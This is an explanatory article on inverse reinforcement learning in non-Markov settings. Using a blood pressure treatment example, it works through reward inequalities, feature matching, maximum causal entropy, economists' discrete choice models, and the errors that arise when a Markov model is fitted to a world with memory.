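# Inferring an expert's objective when the world is not Markovian

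## What does it mean to infer an objective from behaviour, and what is the Markov property?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an objective from observed behaviour. An observer has a record of what an expert did, assumes the expert had an aim, and looks for a numerical version of that aim that would explain the behaviour. This reverses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program receives the objective as a running score and finds good behaviour by trial and error. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, trace the problem to Kalman's work in control theory in 1964 and its present name to Russell in 1998. Economists came to the problem separately, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that economists' models use nearly the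 same mathematics as computer scientists' models.

People want to infer objectives because objectives are often hard to write down. A chess objective can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but driving is harder. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list some of what a driver trades off on a highway, such as following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and a slight preference for the middle lane. Both could drive, but they did not believe they could weight these factors correctly, which is much harder than showing someone how to drive.

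### A doctor's decisions as a mathematical model

Suppose a doctor treats one patient for high blood pressure over many monthly visits. The state, s, is the patient's condition at a visit, including blood pressure, age and other illnesses. The action, a, is the doctor's treatment decision, such as prescribing a drug or changing a dose. The patient's condition then changes, partly by chance, and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each next state s′. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a policy might prescribe the mild drug whenever the reading is high, or choose between two drugs at random.

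The doctor's objective enters as a reward function r(s, a), a number for each state and action. The theory takes the expert to be maximising the sum of these numbers over time. Usually the sum is discounted: a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a good month ten visits from now is worth about a third of a good month today. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted total that the policy earns on average from that state onwards:

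V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor, and its transitions must have the Markov property, defined below.

Suppose the doctor counts 1 for every month of normal blood pressure and subtracts 0.3 for every month of dizziness. A strong drug brings the pressure down to normal every month but always causes dizziness, so it scores 0.7 a month. A mild drug works in 80% of months and has no side effects, so it scores 0.8 a month on average. With γ = 0.9, a steady monthly reward adds up to ten times itself, so the strong drug has a value of 7 and the mild drug a value of 8, and a doctor with this objective prescribes the mild drug.

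### The objective, the performance or the actions

IRL runs that calculation backwards. The observer sees the doctor prescribe the mild drug at every visit and tries to infer what the doctor cares about. Suppose the observer knows how both drugs work and assumes that a normal month counts 1, so that only the penalty c for a dizzy month is unknown. The strong drug earns 1 − c and the mild one 0.8, so the doctor's choice shows only that c is at least 0.2. Penalties of 0.3, 0.5 and 5 all predict the same prescriptions. If the observer drops the assumption about normal months, a reward of zero for everything also fits, because every policy is then equally good. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treat this "degeneracy" as the key issue in IRL. As a heuristic, they prefer, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible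 from the alternatives.

Apprenticeship learning has a different aim, which is to find a policy that does as well as the expert by the expert's own unknown reward. It sounds as if the learner would have to discover the reward first, and Abbeel and Ng's central result is that this is unnecessary. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the learner can measure, here normal months and dizzy months. The doctor's discounted totals are 8 normal months and 0 dizzy ones. Any other policy with those totals is worth exactly as much to the doctor, whatever c may be. More generally, let μ stand for a policy's list of expected discounted feature totals and w for the unknown weights. The value of the policy is w·μ, and if the length of w is at most 1,

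| w·μ(learner) − w·μ(expert) | ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(learner) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ‖μ(learner) − μ(expert)‖

A learner whose totals are within ε of the expert's therefore loses at most ε in value. This guarantee depends on the choice of features. If the doctor also cares about the price of the drugs and price is not one of the features, the totals can match while the performance differs.

Behavioural cloning does not use rewards. The learner fits a function to labelled examples to predict the expert's next action from the state, then acts on the predictions. It does not need to know what the doctor wants or, in its plain form, how the drugs work. Abbeel and Ng's experiments included a crude version for comparison, which repeated the expert's action in states the expert had visited in the record and acted at random in all others.

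Usage of these terms varies. Abbeel and Ng use "apprenticeship learning" for all learning from an expert, including cloning, while Rawat and Rust list it as another name for cloning. The narrower sense, performance judged by the expert's own standard, is more useful because it names an aim that the other two terms don't cover.

### Why anyone would want the objective

A policy cloned from the doctor's behaviour is enough if the patients and the drugs stay the same. Suppose a new drug normalises blood pressure every month but causes dizziness in half of the months. A doctor with a dizziness penalty of 0.3 would score it at 0.85 a month and switch to it. The cloned policy has no examples of the new drug, but a learner with the reward function can calculate the drug's score.

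Rawat and Rust describe a practical case in which a team working on Google Maps inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust also report an experiment by Fu and colleagues, who disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", after training. A controller trained by imitation failed completely, but a reward function learned with a method designed to separate the objective from the training conditions allowed the program to develop a new crawling gait.

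The same example also shows the limit of the argument. If the observer had settled on a penalty of 0.5, the new drug would score 0.75 and the observer would predict that the doctor stays with the mild one. Yet both penalties explain the old record perfectly. Rawat and Rust warn more generally that rewards that imply identical behaviour in one environment can imply different behaviour once the transition probabilities change. An inferred objective carries over to new situations only as far as the evidence, or some added assumption, has narrowed it down.

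Knowing the objective might also let a learner do better than its teacher. Suppose that at one visit in ten the doctor is tired and prescribes the strong drug out of habit, which lowers the doctor's average to 0.79 a month. A policy that copies the doctor faithfully would repeat the mistake, and so would one that matches the doctor's feature totals. A learner with the right reward would prescribe the mild drug every time. But this works only if the learner treats those strong-drug prescriptions as mistakes, and the doctor may have had a reason for them. Behaviour alone does not distinguish a mistake from an unusual preference, so every method for surpassing an expert has to assume something about how experts err.

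There is a decent case for inferring the objective, but it depends on the task. Abbeel and Ng start from the founding presupposition of reinforcement learning, that the reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Osa and colleagues are more guarded and advise choosing whichever description of the behaviour is shorter. Often that is a direct mapping from situations to actions, but for deliberate, long-range planning it tends to be the objective. They give knot-tying by a robot as a task where learning the reward is difficult. Treating a chronic illness over years looks more like long-range planning.

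### The Markov property

Everything so far has assumed that the state at a visit contains whatever matters for the future. That is the Markov property. In symbols, for every step t,

P(sₜ₊₁ | s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Under the Markov property, the probability of the next state given everything that has happened equals its probability given only the present state and action. Someone who knows the present state and action can therefore predict the next state just as well without the earlier history.

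Whether the Markov property holds depends on how the state is described as well as on the world. If the doctor's notes hold only today's blood pressure, the property fails for any patient who once had a bad reaction to a drug, because that reaction changes what the drug will do next time. Adding "reacts badly to this drug" to the state fixes the problem, but someone has to know which fact is missing and be able to record it. Standard IRL algorithms still rely on the property. The short proposal *IRL in General Environments* objects that a system meant to learn human goals could not assume a finite-state Markov world, and would have to handle general environments and identify the human's actions from raw observations.

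The general case drops the state. At each step the expert receives an observation o and takes an action a. The history h is the full sequence up to the present step:

h = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

In a history-dependent environment, the probability of the next observation, P(o | h, a), may depend on any part of the history h as well as on the action a. In *BOFormer*, Hung, Lin and colleagues (2025) define a policy as giving the probability of each action for each history, let the reward depend on the history, and assign value to histories rather than states. An MDP is the special case in which the latest observation makes the rest of h redundant.

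The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) lies between the two. Its state has Markov transitions, as in an MDP, but the decision-maker cannot see the state and receives only observations that carry some information about it. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) is about POMDPs.

A hidden state can make the past matter. Suppose half of all patients are responders, whose blood pressure is normal in 90% of months on a certain drug, while the other half have normal pressure in only 10% of months. No test can tell the two groups apart. Two patients have each taken the drug for two months, and both have a high reading today, but last month one had a normal reading and the other a high one. The first patient's two readings cancel out, so the odds of being a responder are still even and the chance of a normal reading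 next month is 50%. For the second patient, the odds are 81 to 1 against being a responder, and the chance is about 11%. The forecasts differ widely even though the present observation and the action are the same. A doctor who keeps track of those odds is maintaining a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states given the history.

Modelling the world as a POMDP is still a substantive assumption. Hung and colleagues point out that this means assuming a true hidden state that determines the transitions and the reward, whereas the general formulation refers only to observations and actions.

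### Four ways the property fails

An IRL observer works from a record of someone else's decisions, so the Markov property can fail in more ways for the observer than for the doctor.

- The world itself may have memory: an insurer pays for an expensive drug only after two cheaper ones have failed, so the result of prescribing it depends on past prescriptions.
- The state may be hidden from everyone: a narrowed kidney artery that no one has found keeps pushing the pressure up.
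- The expert may see something the observer does not: the patient admits to the doctor, off the record, to skipping pills.
- The expert's goal may depend on the past: the doctor is aiming for three normal readings in a row, and today's reading does not reveal whether it is the first or the third.

Whether a world has memory or a hidden state depends partly on how we describe it. If a drug becomes less effective with long use, someone reading prescriptions would see its effect as depending on past doses, while a physiologist would see it as depending on a hidden state of the body.

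Private information is the case most likely to mislead, because the observer may have no sign that anything is missing. Osa and colleagues give the example of a person who walks around an obstacle that the watching robot cannot detect. The robot learns to make the same detour where there is nothing to avoid. But private information does not always break the Markov property. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, a private influence affects every choice but is drawn afresh at each step, given the current state. The record then stays Markov, and the choices just look random. The property can fail when the private fact persists. If the patient skips pills month after month, the doctor's earlier prescriptions reflect what the doctor knows, so they help to predict the next one even when the recorded state is the same.

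A reward can depend on the history even when the world's next state depends only on its current state and the action taken. Hung and colleagues studied how to choose which designs to test when several aims conflict, such as the size of a 3D model and the quality of its images. The gain from testing a design depends on which trade-offs earlier tests have covered, so the reward depends on the history. Their program was given the reward and did not have to infer it from an expert. It found better sets of designs when it used several past steps than when it used only one.

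These failures can look alike in the data. Suppose two patients have the same reading today but had different readings last spring, and the doctor gives one the mild drug and the other the strong drug. The doctor may be following the insurer's rules, guessing at an undiagnosed condition, responding to a remark made in the consulting room, or trying to complete a run of normal readings. An observer who assumes a Markov world cannot use any of these explanations, and has to attribute the difference to chance or to a preference the doctor may not have.

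## Why do the standard methods assume a Markov decision process?

The standard methods assume a Markov decision process mostly because it makes the calculations possible. Three papers, published in 2000, 2004 and 2010, introduced many of the techniques used in inverse reinforcement learning, and all three make this assumption. Their central arguments about rewards and behaviour require much weaker assumptions. The Markov property matters when an algorithm has to store a value for every situation, plan against a trial reward, or estimate a probability from repeated cases.

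### The inequalities a reward must satisfy

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell start with an observer who knows the transition probabilities and the expert's entire policy, and who wants to find every reward function that would make that policy optimal. The reward R(s) depends only on the state. Let a₁ be the expert's action in each state. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under the expert's actions, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state, and let Pₐ be the corresponding table for some other action a.

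The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever state follows. With the values and rewards stacked into vectors V and R, and I for the identity matrix,

V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

This is the Bellman equation for the expert's policy. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture on the paper, derives the rest in a few lines. A policy is optimal exactly when nobody can gain, in any state, by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. The present reward R(s) is the same for every action, so it cancels, and only the prospects for the next state count. The expert's policy is therefore optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

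(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

with one inequality for each state.

In the blood pressure example, let each month be normal, high or dizzy (normal pressure with dizziness), with rewards of 1, 0 and 1 − c. The mild drug leads to a normal month with probability 0.8 and a high one with probability 0.2, while the strong drug always leads to a dizzy month. Each drug's effects are the same from every state, so later months cancel out of the comparison and all three inequalities reduce to 0.8 − (1 − c) ≥ 0. The penalty c must be at least 0.2, as before.

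Because the inequalities are linear in R, an observer can use linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, to pick one reward from the many that fit. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a program that maximises the total gap between the expert's actions and the alternatives, with a cap on the size of any reward and a penalty that keeps most rewards at zero. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reproduces one of Ng and Russell's examples, in which only one state has a reward.

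Giving V one entry per state assumes the Markov property, because it means that two patients in the same state have the same prospects, whatever happened to them earlier. In a history-dependent environment their prospects may differ, so each history needs its own value. The optimality test still works. After every history the expert can reach, the expert's action must be worth at least as much as any other, and these inequalities stay linear because value is still a sum of rewards weighted by probabilities. But the values no longer solve a finite system of equations. In an MDP, a patient whose pressure returns to normal is back in a state whose value is already among the unknowns. A history only gets longer, so every equation brings in new unknowns and there is no matrix to invert. With three conditions and two drugs, the MDP has three inequalities, while a history-dependent environment has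 about a billion possible histories by the twelfth visit.

The Brown University slides also describe a version for observers who do not know the transition probabilities. It estimates the value of each policy by Monte Carlo, averaging the rewards over many complete runs. This average is valid in any process because it does not require knowing the patient's state halfway through a run. The idea of comparing whole policies from the start has lasted longer than the original algorithm, which the slides describe as impractical but an important first step.

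### Matching the expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng built their method on such comparisons. Their guarantee, that a learner with nearly the expert's feature totals earns nearly the expert's reward, does not involve transition probabilities at all. Let φₜ be the list of features at step t and w their unknown weights. Then

E[ Σ γᵗ w·φₜ ] = w·E[ Σ γᵗ φₜ ] = w·μ

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected total reward is the same weighted sum of the expected feature totals. This follows from linearity of expectation, which holds for any random process. The features may depend on the past, such as whether a reading is the third normal one in a row. A learner whose totals are within ε of the expert's loses at most ε in a world with memory, just as in an MDP.

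Someone still has to find such a learner. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does it by repeated guessing:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest possible margin.
3. Stop if that margin is ε or less.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for a reward with those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

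Suppose the learner begins by always prescribing the strong drug. Its discounted totals are 10 normal months and 10 dizzy ones, against the doctor's 8 and 0. The weights with the widest margin are proportional to the doctor's totals minus the learner's, (−2, −10). After scaling, they are about −0.2 for a normal month and −0.98 for a dizzy one. The best policy for that reward is to prescribe the mild drug every time. Its totals equal the doctor's, so the algorithm stops. The learner now treats patients as the doctor does, but its reward slightly penalizes normal blood pressure.

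Often the expert's totals lie between those of several policies. The designer can then inspect the collection and choose one, or mix them by drawing a policy at random at the start and following it throughout. (Even in an MDP, then, the output may need a little memory, since whoever follows it must remember the draw.)

Abbeel and Ng bound the effort involved. With k features, each between 0 and 1, and weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, the number of iterations is at most of the order of

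k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) )

and to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ it is enough to have m demonstrations, where

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

Neither formula depends on the number of states. With two features, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 0.5 on totals that can reach 10, and 95% confidence, about 7,000 patient records are enough, regardless of how many conditions a patient can be in. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer demonstrations were enough in Abbeel and Ng's experiments.

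Neither proof uses the transition probabilities. The bound on iterations follows from a geometric argument that each new optimal policy shrinks the remaining distance to the expert's totals by at least a fixed factor. The bound on demonstrations comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to be from its expectation. Here the inequality is applied to whole demonstrations, so the months within one patient's record can depend on one another in any way. Both bounds therefore also hold in history-dependent environments if the demonstrations are independent and the learner can carry out step 4.

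Step 4 is the hard part. On every iteration, the algorithm runs a planner, a routine that takes a reward and returns the best policy. In Abbeel and Ng's main test, a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, the planner was value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each of the 16,384 cells from the values of its neighbours until the values settle. For a driving simulator, they ran the algorithm for 30 iterations, solving a simplified version with a finite set of states. From two minutes of demonstration per style, the program learned recognisable imitations of five driving styles, including hitting as many cars as possible.

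The planner is also why so few demonstrations were enough. On the grid, rewards varied only between 64 large regions, so the learner had only 64 weights to estimate. The planner then computed what to do in every cell. A learner that simply copied the expert needed far more demonstrations to do well, because it had to see the expert act almost everywhere. In a world with memory, the guarantee about totals still holds, but the learner may have no planner to turn a few weights into a full policy.

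Another, smaller problem is that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches among stationary policies, which choose actions from the present state alone. This restriction does no harm in an MDP, because some stationary policy is always optimal. In a history-dependent environment, it may be impossible for any stationary policy, or any mixture of them, to match the expert's totals, however long the algorithm runs.

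### Maximum causal entropy

Matching totals still leaves open how the learner should act. Usually no optimal policy has exactly the totals of a fallible human expert, while many partly random policies do. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, choose among them by entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Of all the policies that match the expert's totals, they take the least predictable, on the principle that a model should commit itself to nothing beyond the evidence. They define the causal entropy of a policy as

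H = Σₜ E[ −log P(Aₜ | S₁:ₜ, A₁:ₜ₋₁) ]

where S₁:ₜ means all the states up to step t and A₁:ₜ₋₁ all the earlier actions. The word "causal" refers to the conditioning. Each action may depend on what the expert has already seen and never on what comes later.

Earlier maximum-entropy models lacked that restriction, and the omission distorts any problem that involves chance. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a state worth 0. Its expected value is 1. A model that ignores the order of events gives it a value of log(0.9·e⁰ + 0.1·e¹⁰), or about 7.7, as if the expert could more or less choose the outcome. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the result as a bias towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. When Ziebart and colleagues simulated three agents chasing and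 avoiding one another on a small grid, the causal model consistently predicted the agents' moves better than the earlier kind.

Ziebart and colleagues choose the probabilities P(Aₜ | S₁:ₜ, A₁:ₜ₋₁) that maximise H while matching the expert's expected features, given the probability of each new state. This problem is not Markov, because the action probabilities are conditioned on the entire past and the probability of the next state may depend on the entire past too. They assume only afterwards, "for explanatory simplicity", that the dynamics are Markov and that the features add up step by step. Gleave and Toyer also read the original formulation as general and the Markov case as a simplification.

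With those assumptions, the solution is a recursion that runs backwards from the last step. Let θ be the weights on the features F, which play the part of the reward. Then

Q(s, a) = θ·F(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

P(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

where the first sum runs over next states s′, and V is zero after the final step. Ordinary planning has the same form, except that V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) instead of the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The softer version makes better actions exponentially more likely without ruling out the others.

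A strictly optimal doctor would prescribe both drugs only if they were exactly equal in value. In the maximum causal entropy model, a doctor may prescribe both even when she values one more, and an observer can infer how much more from how often she prescribes each. If she prescribes the mild drug at nine visits in ten, its Q-value is higher by log 9, or about 2.2. This inference is only as reliable as the assumption that doctors err in the way the model describes.

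To fit the weights θ, the algorithm alternates between two passes. The backward pass solves the recursion for the current θ. The forward pass calculates how often the resulting policy would visit each state, then uses this to compute the policy's expected feature totals. The gradient, the direction in which to adjust θ, is the expert's totals minus the model's. If the doctor's patients had more normal months than the model predicts, the weight on normal months goes up.

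Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on a simulated helicopter, using five deliberately noisy attempts at hovering. An earlier method, which looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations optimal, did badly because no such reward existed. The optimal controller for the maximum causal entropy reward always did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. That guarantee depends on the cost being quadratic in the helicopter's position and controls.

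### The same recursion for whole histories

Removing the Markov assumption requires only a change of symbols. Let h be the history so far and h′ the same history extended by the action and the next observation. Then

Q(h, a) = θ·F(h, a) + E[ V(h′) | h, a ]

V(h) = log Σₐ exp Q(h, a)

P(a | h) = exp( Q(h, a) − V(h) )

The argument for this starts at the last step, where the history is fixed and one action remains. The problem is to choose probabilities p(a) that maximise the expected reward plus entropy, Σ p(a)[Q(h, a) − log p(a)]. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the maximum is log Σₐ exp Q(h, a), achieved when the probabilities are proportional to exp Q(h, a). That maximum is V(h). Substituting it into the previous step gives a problem of the same form, so the same result applies at each step back to the start. The argument holds even if two histories with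 the same latest observation have different values. The gradient is also unchanged, and an observer with a simulator could estimate the model's totals by averaging complete runs.

The history version can give quite different predictions for two patients with the same reading today, while a recursion over today's reading must give the same prediction for both. Based on their records, the two patients with the same high reading today have a 50% and an 11% chance of a normal reading on the first drug. Suppose a second drug works 30% of the time for everyone, a normal month is worth 4, and only one decision remains. For the first patient, the two drugs have Q-values of 2.0 and 1.2, so the model predicts that the doctor will choose the first drug 69% of the time. For the second patient, the Q-values are 0.44 and 1.2, so the model predicts that the doctor will choose the first drug 32% of the time.

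Ziebart and colleagues fitted a policy of this kind to a simulated mechanic diagnosing a car that will not start. At each step, the mechanic tests or repairs a part without knowing the condition of the others. The features were the cost to the owner, the mechanic's profit and the time taken, and the fitted policy depended on every earlier test, result and repair. It predicted the mechanic's next action better than a simple model based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data. But the experiment was favourable because nearly every part was either working or broken, and Ziebart and colleagues supplied the exact probabilities of each fault.

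Statistical guarantees can also still apply when histories are treated as states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves, for a closely related formulation, that the squared error in the weights, suitably scaled, falls in proportion to 1/n with n demonstrations. The proof assumes an MDP with a fixed number of steps, but the state space can be infinite and the transition rules can differ from step to step, so a history can serve as the state. The demonstrations need not cover every state. The result does assume that the learner minimises the fitting criterion, which again means finding the best policy for each trial reward.

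They also correct a detail of the 2010 account. Ziebart and colleagues treat matching the totals as equivalent to maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, with a finite record, this equivalence holds when transitions are deterministic, but random transitions add a correction for how much better or worse the recorded patients fared than expected. The correction averages out to zero with unlimited data. With a finite record, the two criteria can favour different weights, and maximum likelihood may be harder to compute.

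### The economists' version

Economists call their version of the problem dynamic discrete choice, and a standard example is Rust's 1987 model of when to replace a bus engine. The decision-maker always picks the action a with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a private shock for that action, and never randomises. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the choice probabilities follow the same exponential formula as in the maximum causal entropy model.

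Kang proves that, with suitable scaling, the two models have the same Q-values, the same policy and the same distribution of data, so we cannot tell from any record of a doctor's behaviour whether the doctor is choosing partly at random or responding to fleeting private reasons. The interpretations still differ, and Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why a person should care about the entropy of a policy.

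Kang sets the proof in an MDP whose rules stay constant over time, but its central step concerns one decision at a time and works equally well with h in place of s. The economists' models also need a second assumption of the same kind, that each shock is a fresh draw given the current state. Rawat and Rust describe this assumption as restrictive and driven by computational considerations. Rust also developed the bus-engine model, so this is about as direct an explanation of the motive as the literature offers. Methods that allow shocks to persist exist but remain burdensome.

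### What a state saves

Inferring rewards takes a lot of computation even in an MDP, and far more without the Markov assumption. Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm searches over reward parameters in an outer loop and solves the whole decision problem for each trial value in an inner loop. Each step of the inner loop takes on the order of |S|³ operations, where |S| is the number of states, or about a billion operations for a thousand states. Describing the state by d continuous variables, each divided into N levels, gives Nᵈ states. If the state has to include the whole history, the exponent grows with every visit.

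MDPs can be hard to solve too. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers replace impossibly large tables with neural networks that estimate a state's value from its description, and in principle a network could also take a history as its input. But the convergence guarantees they report depend on further conditions, such as the network being able to represent the true values. That is a much stronger assumption when the values depend on everything that has ever happened to a patient.

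A state also lets an observer summarise a policy in a compact table of visit frequencies. The forward pass in the 2010 algorithm calculates this month's frequencies from last month's alone, which is valid only under the Markov property. In an MDP with constant rules, the discounted frequencies also determine a stationary policy, because dividing the frequency of a state-action pair by the frequency of the state gives the probability of taking that action there. A history has a frequency too, based on the probability of reaching it, and the same division recovers the policy. But a run never returns to an earlier history, so each step needs a new and longer list of frequencies, most of which soon become too small to estimate from a record.

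An observer could count observations and actions instead. Matching those counts would still match the expert's value if the reward depended only on the current observation and action, but it would not determine the policy. Suppose two drugs are equally effective. One doctor alternates between them each month, starting with either at random, while another tosses a coin every month to choose. Their expected counts are the same, but the first doctor will never give a patient the same drug two months in a row, even if the patient needs it.

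Finally, a state lets the observer pool data. To estimate P(s′ | s, a), the observer collects every month in which any patient was in state s and received treatment a, and counts what followed. A clinic may have thousands of records of a high reading followed by the mild drug, but very few patients who share the same twelve months of readings and prescriptions. Ng and Russell's inequalities need the expert's action in every state, which an observer can also find by pooling the months spent in each state. Hotz and Miller's shortcut, popular among economists, avoids solving the decision problem repeatedly by starting from the observed frequency of each choice in each state. Even methods that never explicitly estimate transition probabilities treat each recorded step from s to s′ as another draw from a common distribution.

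## What goes wrong when a Markov model is fitted to a world with memory?

Fitting a Markov model to a world with memory can give an observer the wrong objective and a poor policy, however much data they have. Suppose a drug relieves a patient's pain, but only if the patient did not take it at the previous visit. The doctor's objective adds 1 for relief and subtracts 0.2 for each dose. The relief wears off between visits, so the patient looks the same at every visit.

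The doctor alternates drug and rest. A dose after a rest earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and a rest earns 0, so the doctor averages 0.4 per visit. No other schedule does better. Dosing at every visit loses 0.2 at each visit after the first, and dosing at every third visit averages about 0.27 per visit.

Suppose an observer knows the cost of a dose but not the value of relief, v, and ignores the past, treating every visit as the same state. In the record, relief follows every dose and never follows a rest, and the doctor gives the drug at half of the visits. With only one state, today's choice cannot affect later visits, so the observer calculates that a dose is worth v − 0.2 and a rest is worth 0. An even split implies that the two are equally good, both for an optimal doctor and in the maximum causal entropy model, so v − 0.2 = 0 and the observer concludes that relief is worth 0.2, a fifth of its true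 value.

Under this conclusion, the policy is to toss a coin at each visit. In the fitted model, this policy gives a dose at half of the visits and produces relief at half, as the doctor does. In the real world, a dose works only if the previous toss came up "rest", so relief comes at a quarter of the visits. Under the doctor's reward, the policy earns 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15 per visit. The guarantee for learners who match the expert's feature totals does not apply, because the totals match only in the model.

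Telling the observer the true value of relief would make things worse. The best policy in the fitted model would then be to give the drug at every visit:

| Policy | Earnings per visit in the fitted model | Earnings per visit in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate drug and rest | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Toss a coin | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Drug at every visit | 0.8 | −0.2 |

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) reports a similar effect in a simple video game whose targets had moving bullseyes. A Markov model could predict every pixel except the bullseyes, because their movement depended on more than the current frame. The errors built up over simulated play until one planning method failed completely. Planning worked better with a reward function learned from data than with the game's true reward function.

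The observer can't detect the problem from the fit, either. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out, any policy that gives every action a positive probability can be explained by some reward, but that reward need not be the expert's own if the behavioural model is wrong. An even split between drug and rest fits the one-state model perfectly. To notice a problem, the observer would have to look at the order of the visits. If a coin flip decided each visit, drug and rest would alternate perfectly for 20 visits only about once in 500,000 tries.

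### Averages over the expert's own histories

The observer's estimate that a dose always brings relief is a correct summary of the record. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, gives the general formula for such estimates. If h is the true history and s is the part of it that the observer keeps, the fitted transition probabilities are

p(s′ | s, a) = Σₕ B(h | s, a) · P(s′ | h, a)

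where the weights B(h | s, a) add up to 1. When the observer estimates p by counting, B is the share of each history h among the occasions in the record when the expert took action a in state s. In a Markov world, P(s′ | h, a) is the same for every history that ends in s, so the weights make no difference. In a world with memory they do, and *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that weights produced by someone's behaviour always depend on that person's policy as well as on the environment.

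Whether a dose of the drug works depends only on the last visit. It always works after a rest and never works after another dose. The alternating doctor gives every dose after a rest, so the fitted probability of relief is 1. Records from a doctor who tosses a coin would give ½, and those from one who always prescribes the drug would give a figure close to 0. Each figure is correct only for the policy that produced it. More records from the alternating doctor would not help, because that doctor never gives two doses in a row.

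Ignoring the past is sometimes harmless. Hutter proves that the best policy in the averaged model is also nearly optimal in the real world if the true values of the actions depend, at least approximately, only on s, even when the transition probabilities depend on the history. Suppose a drug causes either headaches or stomach aches, depending on what the patient took last year. If the doctor minds both equally and they have the same consequences, the doctor can choose just as well with a model that averages over what the patient took. This may be one reason why methods designed for MDPs often work outside them. But it helps little in IRL, because whether the doctor minds both equally depends on the reward, which the observer does not know.

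One-step averages also leave out how events are connected over time. Abbeel and Ng's *Learning first-order Markov models for control* gives the example of a walker who moves one step left or right at each tick. After 100 ticks, the walker is typically about 10 steps from the start if the steps are independent, but 100 steps away if every step repeats the first. Across many walks, half of the steps go left and half go right in both cases, so the standard method fits the same model to both.

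One experiment used a grid where a short route to the goal ran beside squares with a penalty of 500 and a longer route avoided them. Random disturbances sometimes pushed the traveller off course. When the disturbances tended to persist in one direction, the standard model underestimated the sideways drift and produced worse policies than a Markov model fitted to predict several steps ahead. When the disturbances were only weakly correlated, the two models did about equally well. The multi-step model learned from 200,000 steps of random exploration, though, and an observer of a single expert has no comparable data.

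Abbeel and Ng also give a condition under which a fitted model is safe to plan with. If the model predicts every policy's value to within ε, the policy that is best in the model has a true value within 2ε of the best possible. The drug model predicts the value of the doctor's policy exactly, but it is off by 1 per visit for the policy of giving a dose at every visit, which a planner with the true reward would choose.

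### Theorems about a wrong transition function

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how wrong an observer's assumptions can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. The observer has unlimited data and finds a reward that would produce the expert's behaviour if the assumptions were true. The assumptions are robust to a given error if every reward the observer might find has the same optimal policies as the true one.

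Their main argument uses an operation called S′-redistribution. It applies to rewards R(s, a, s′) that can depend on the next state s′ as well as on the present state and action. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as any change from a reward R₁ to a reward R₂ that keeps the expected reward of every action in every state the same:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′)

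where the sums run over next states s′. Take the mild blood pressure drug, which works in 80% of months. If a normal month on the drug counts 1 and a high one counts 0, the average is 0.8. If a normal month counts 0 and a high one counts 4, the average is also 0.8. The second doctor wants the drug to fail, yet both doctors prescribe it equally often, because only the average affects the choice.

The standard behavioural models all give the same policy before and after S′-redistribution. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any such model, an observer whose transition probabilities differ at all from the true ones cannot be sure of finding a reward with the right optimal policies, whichever environment the reward is meant for.

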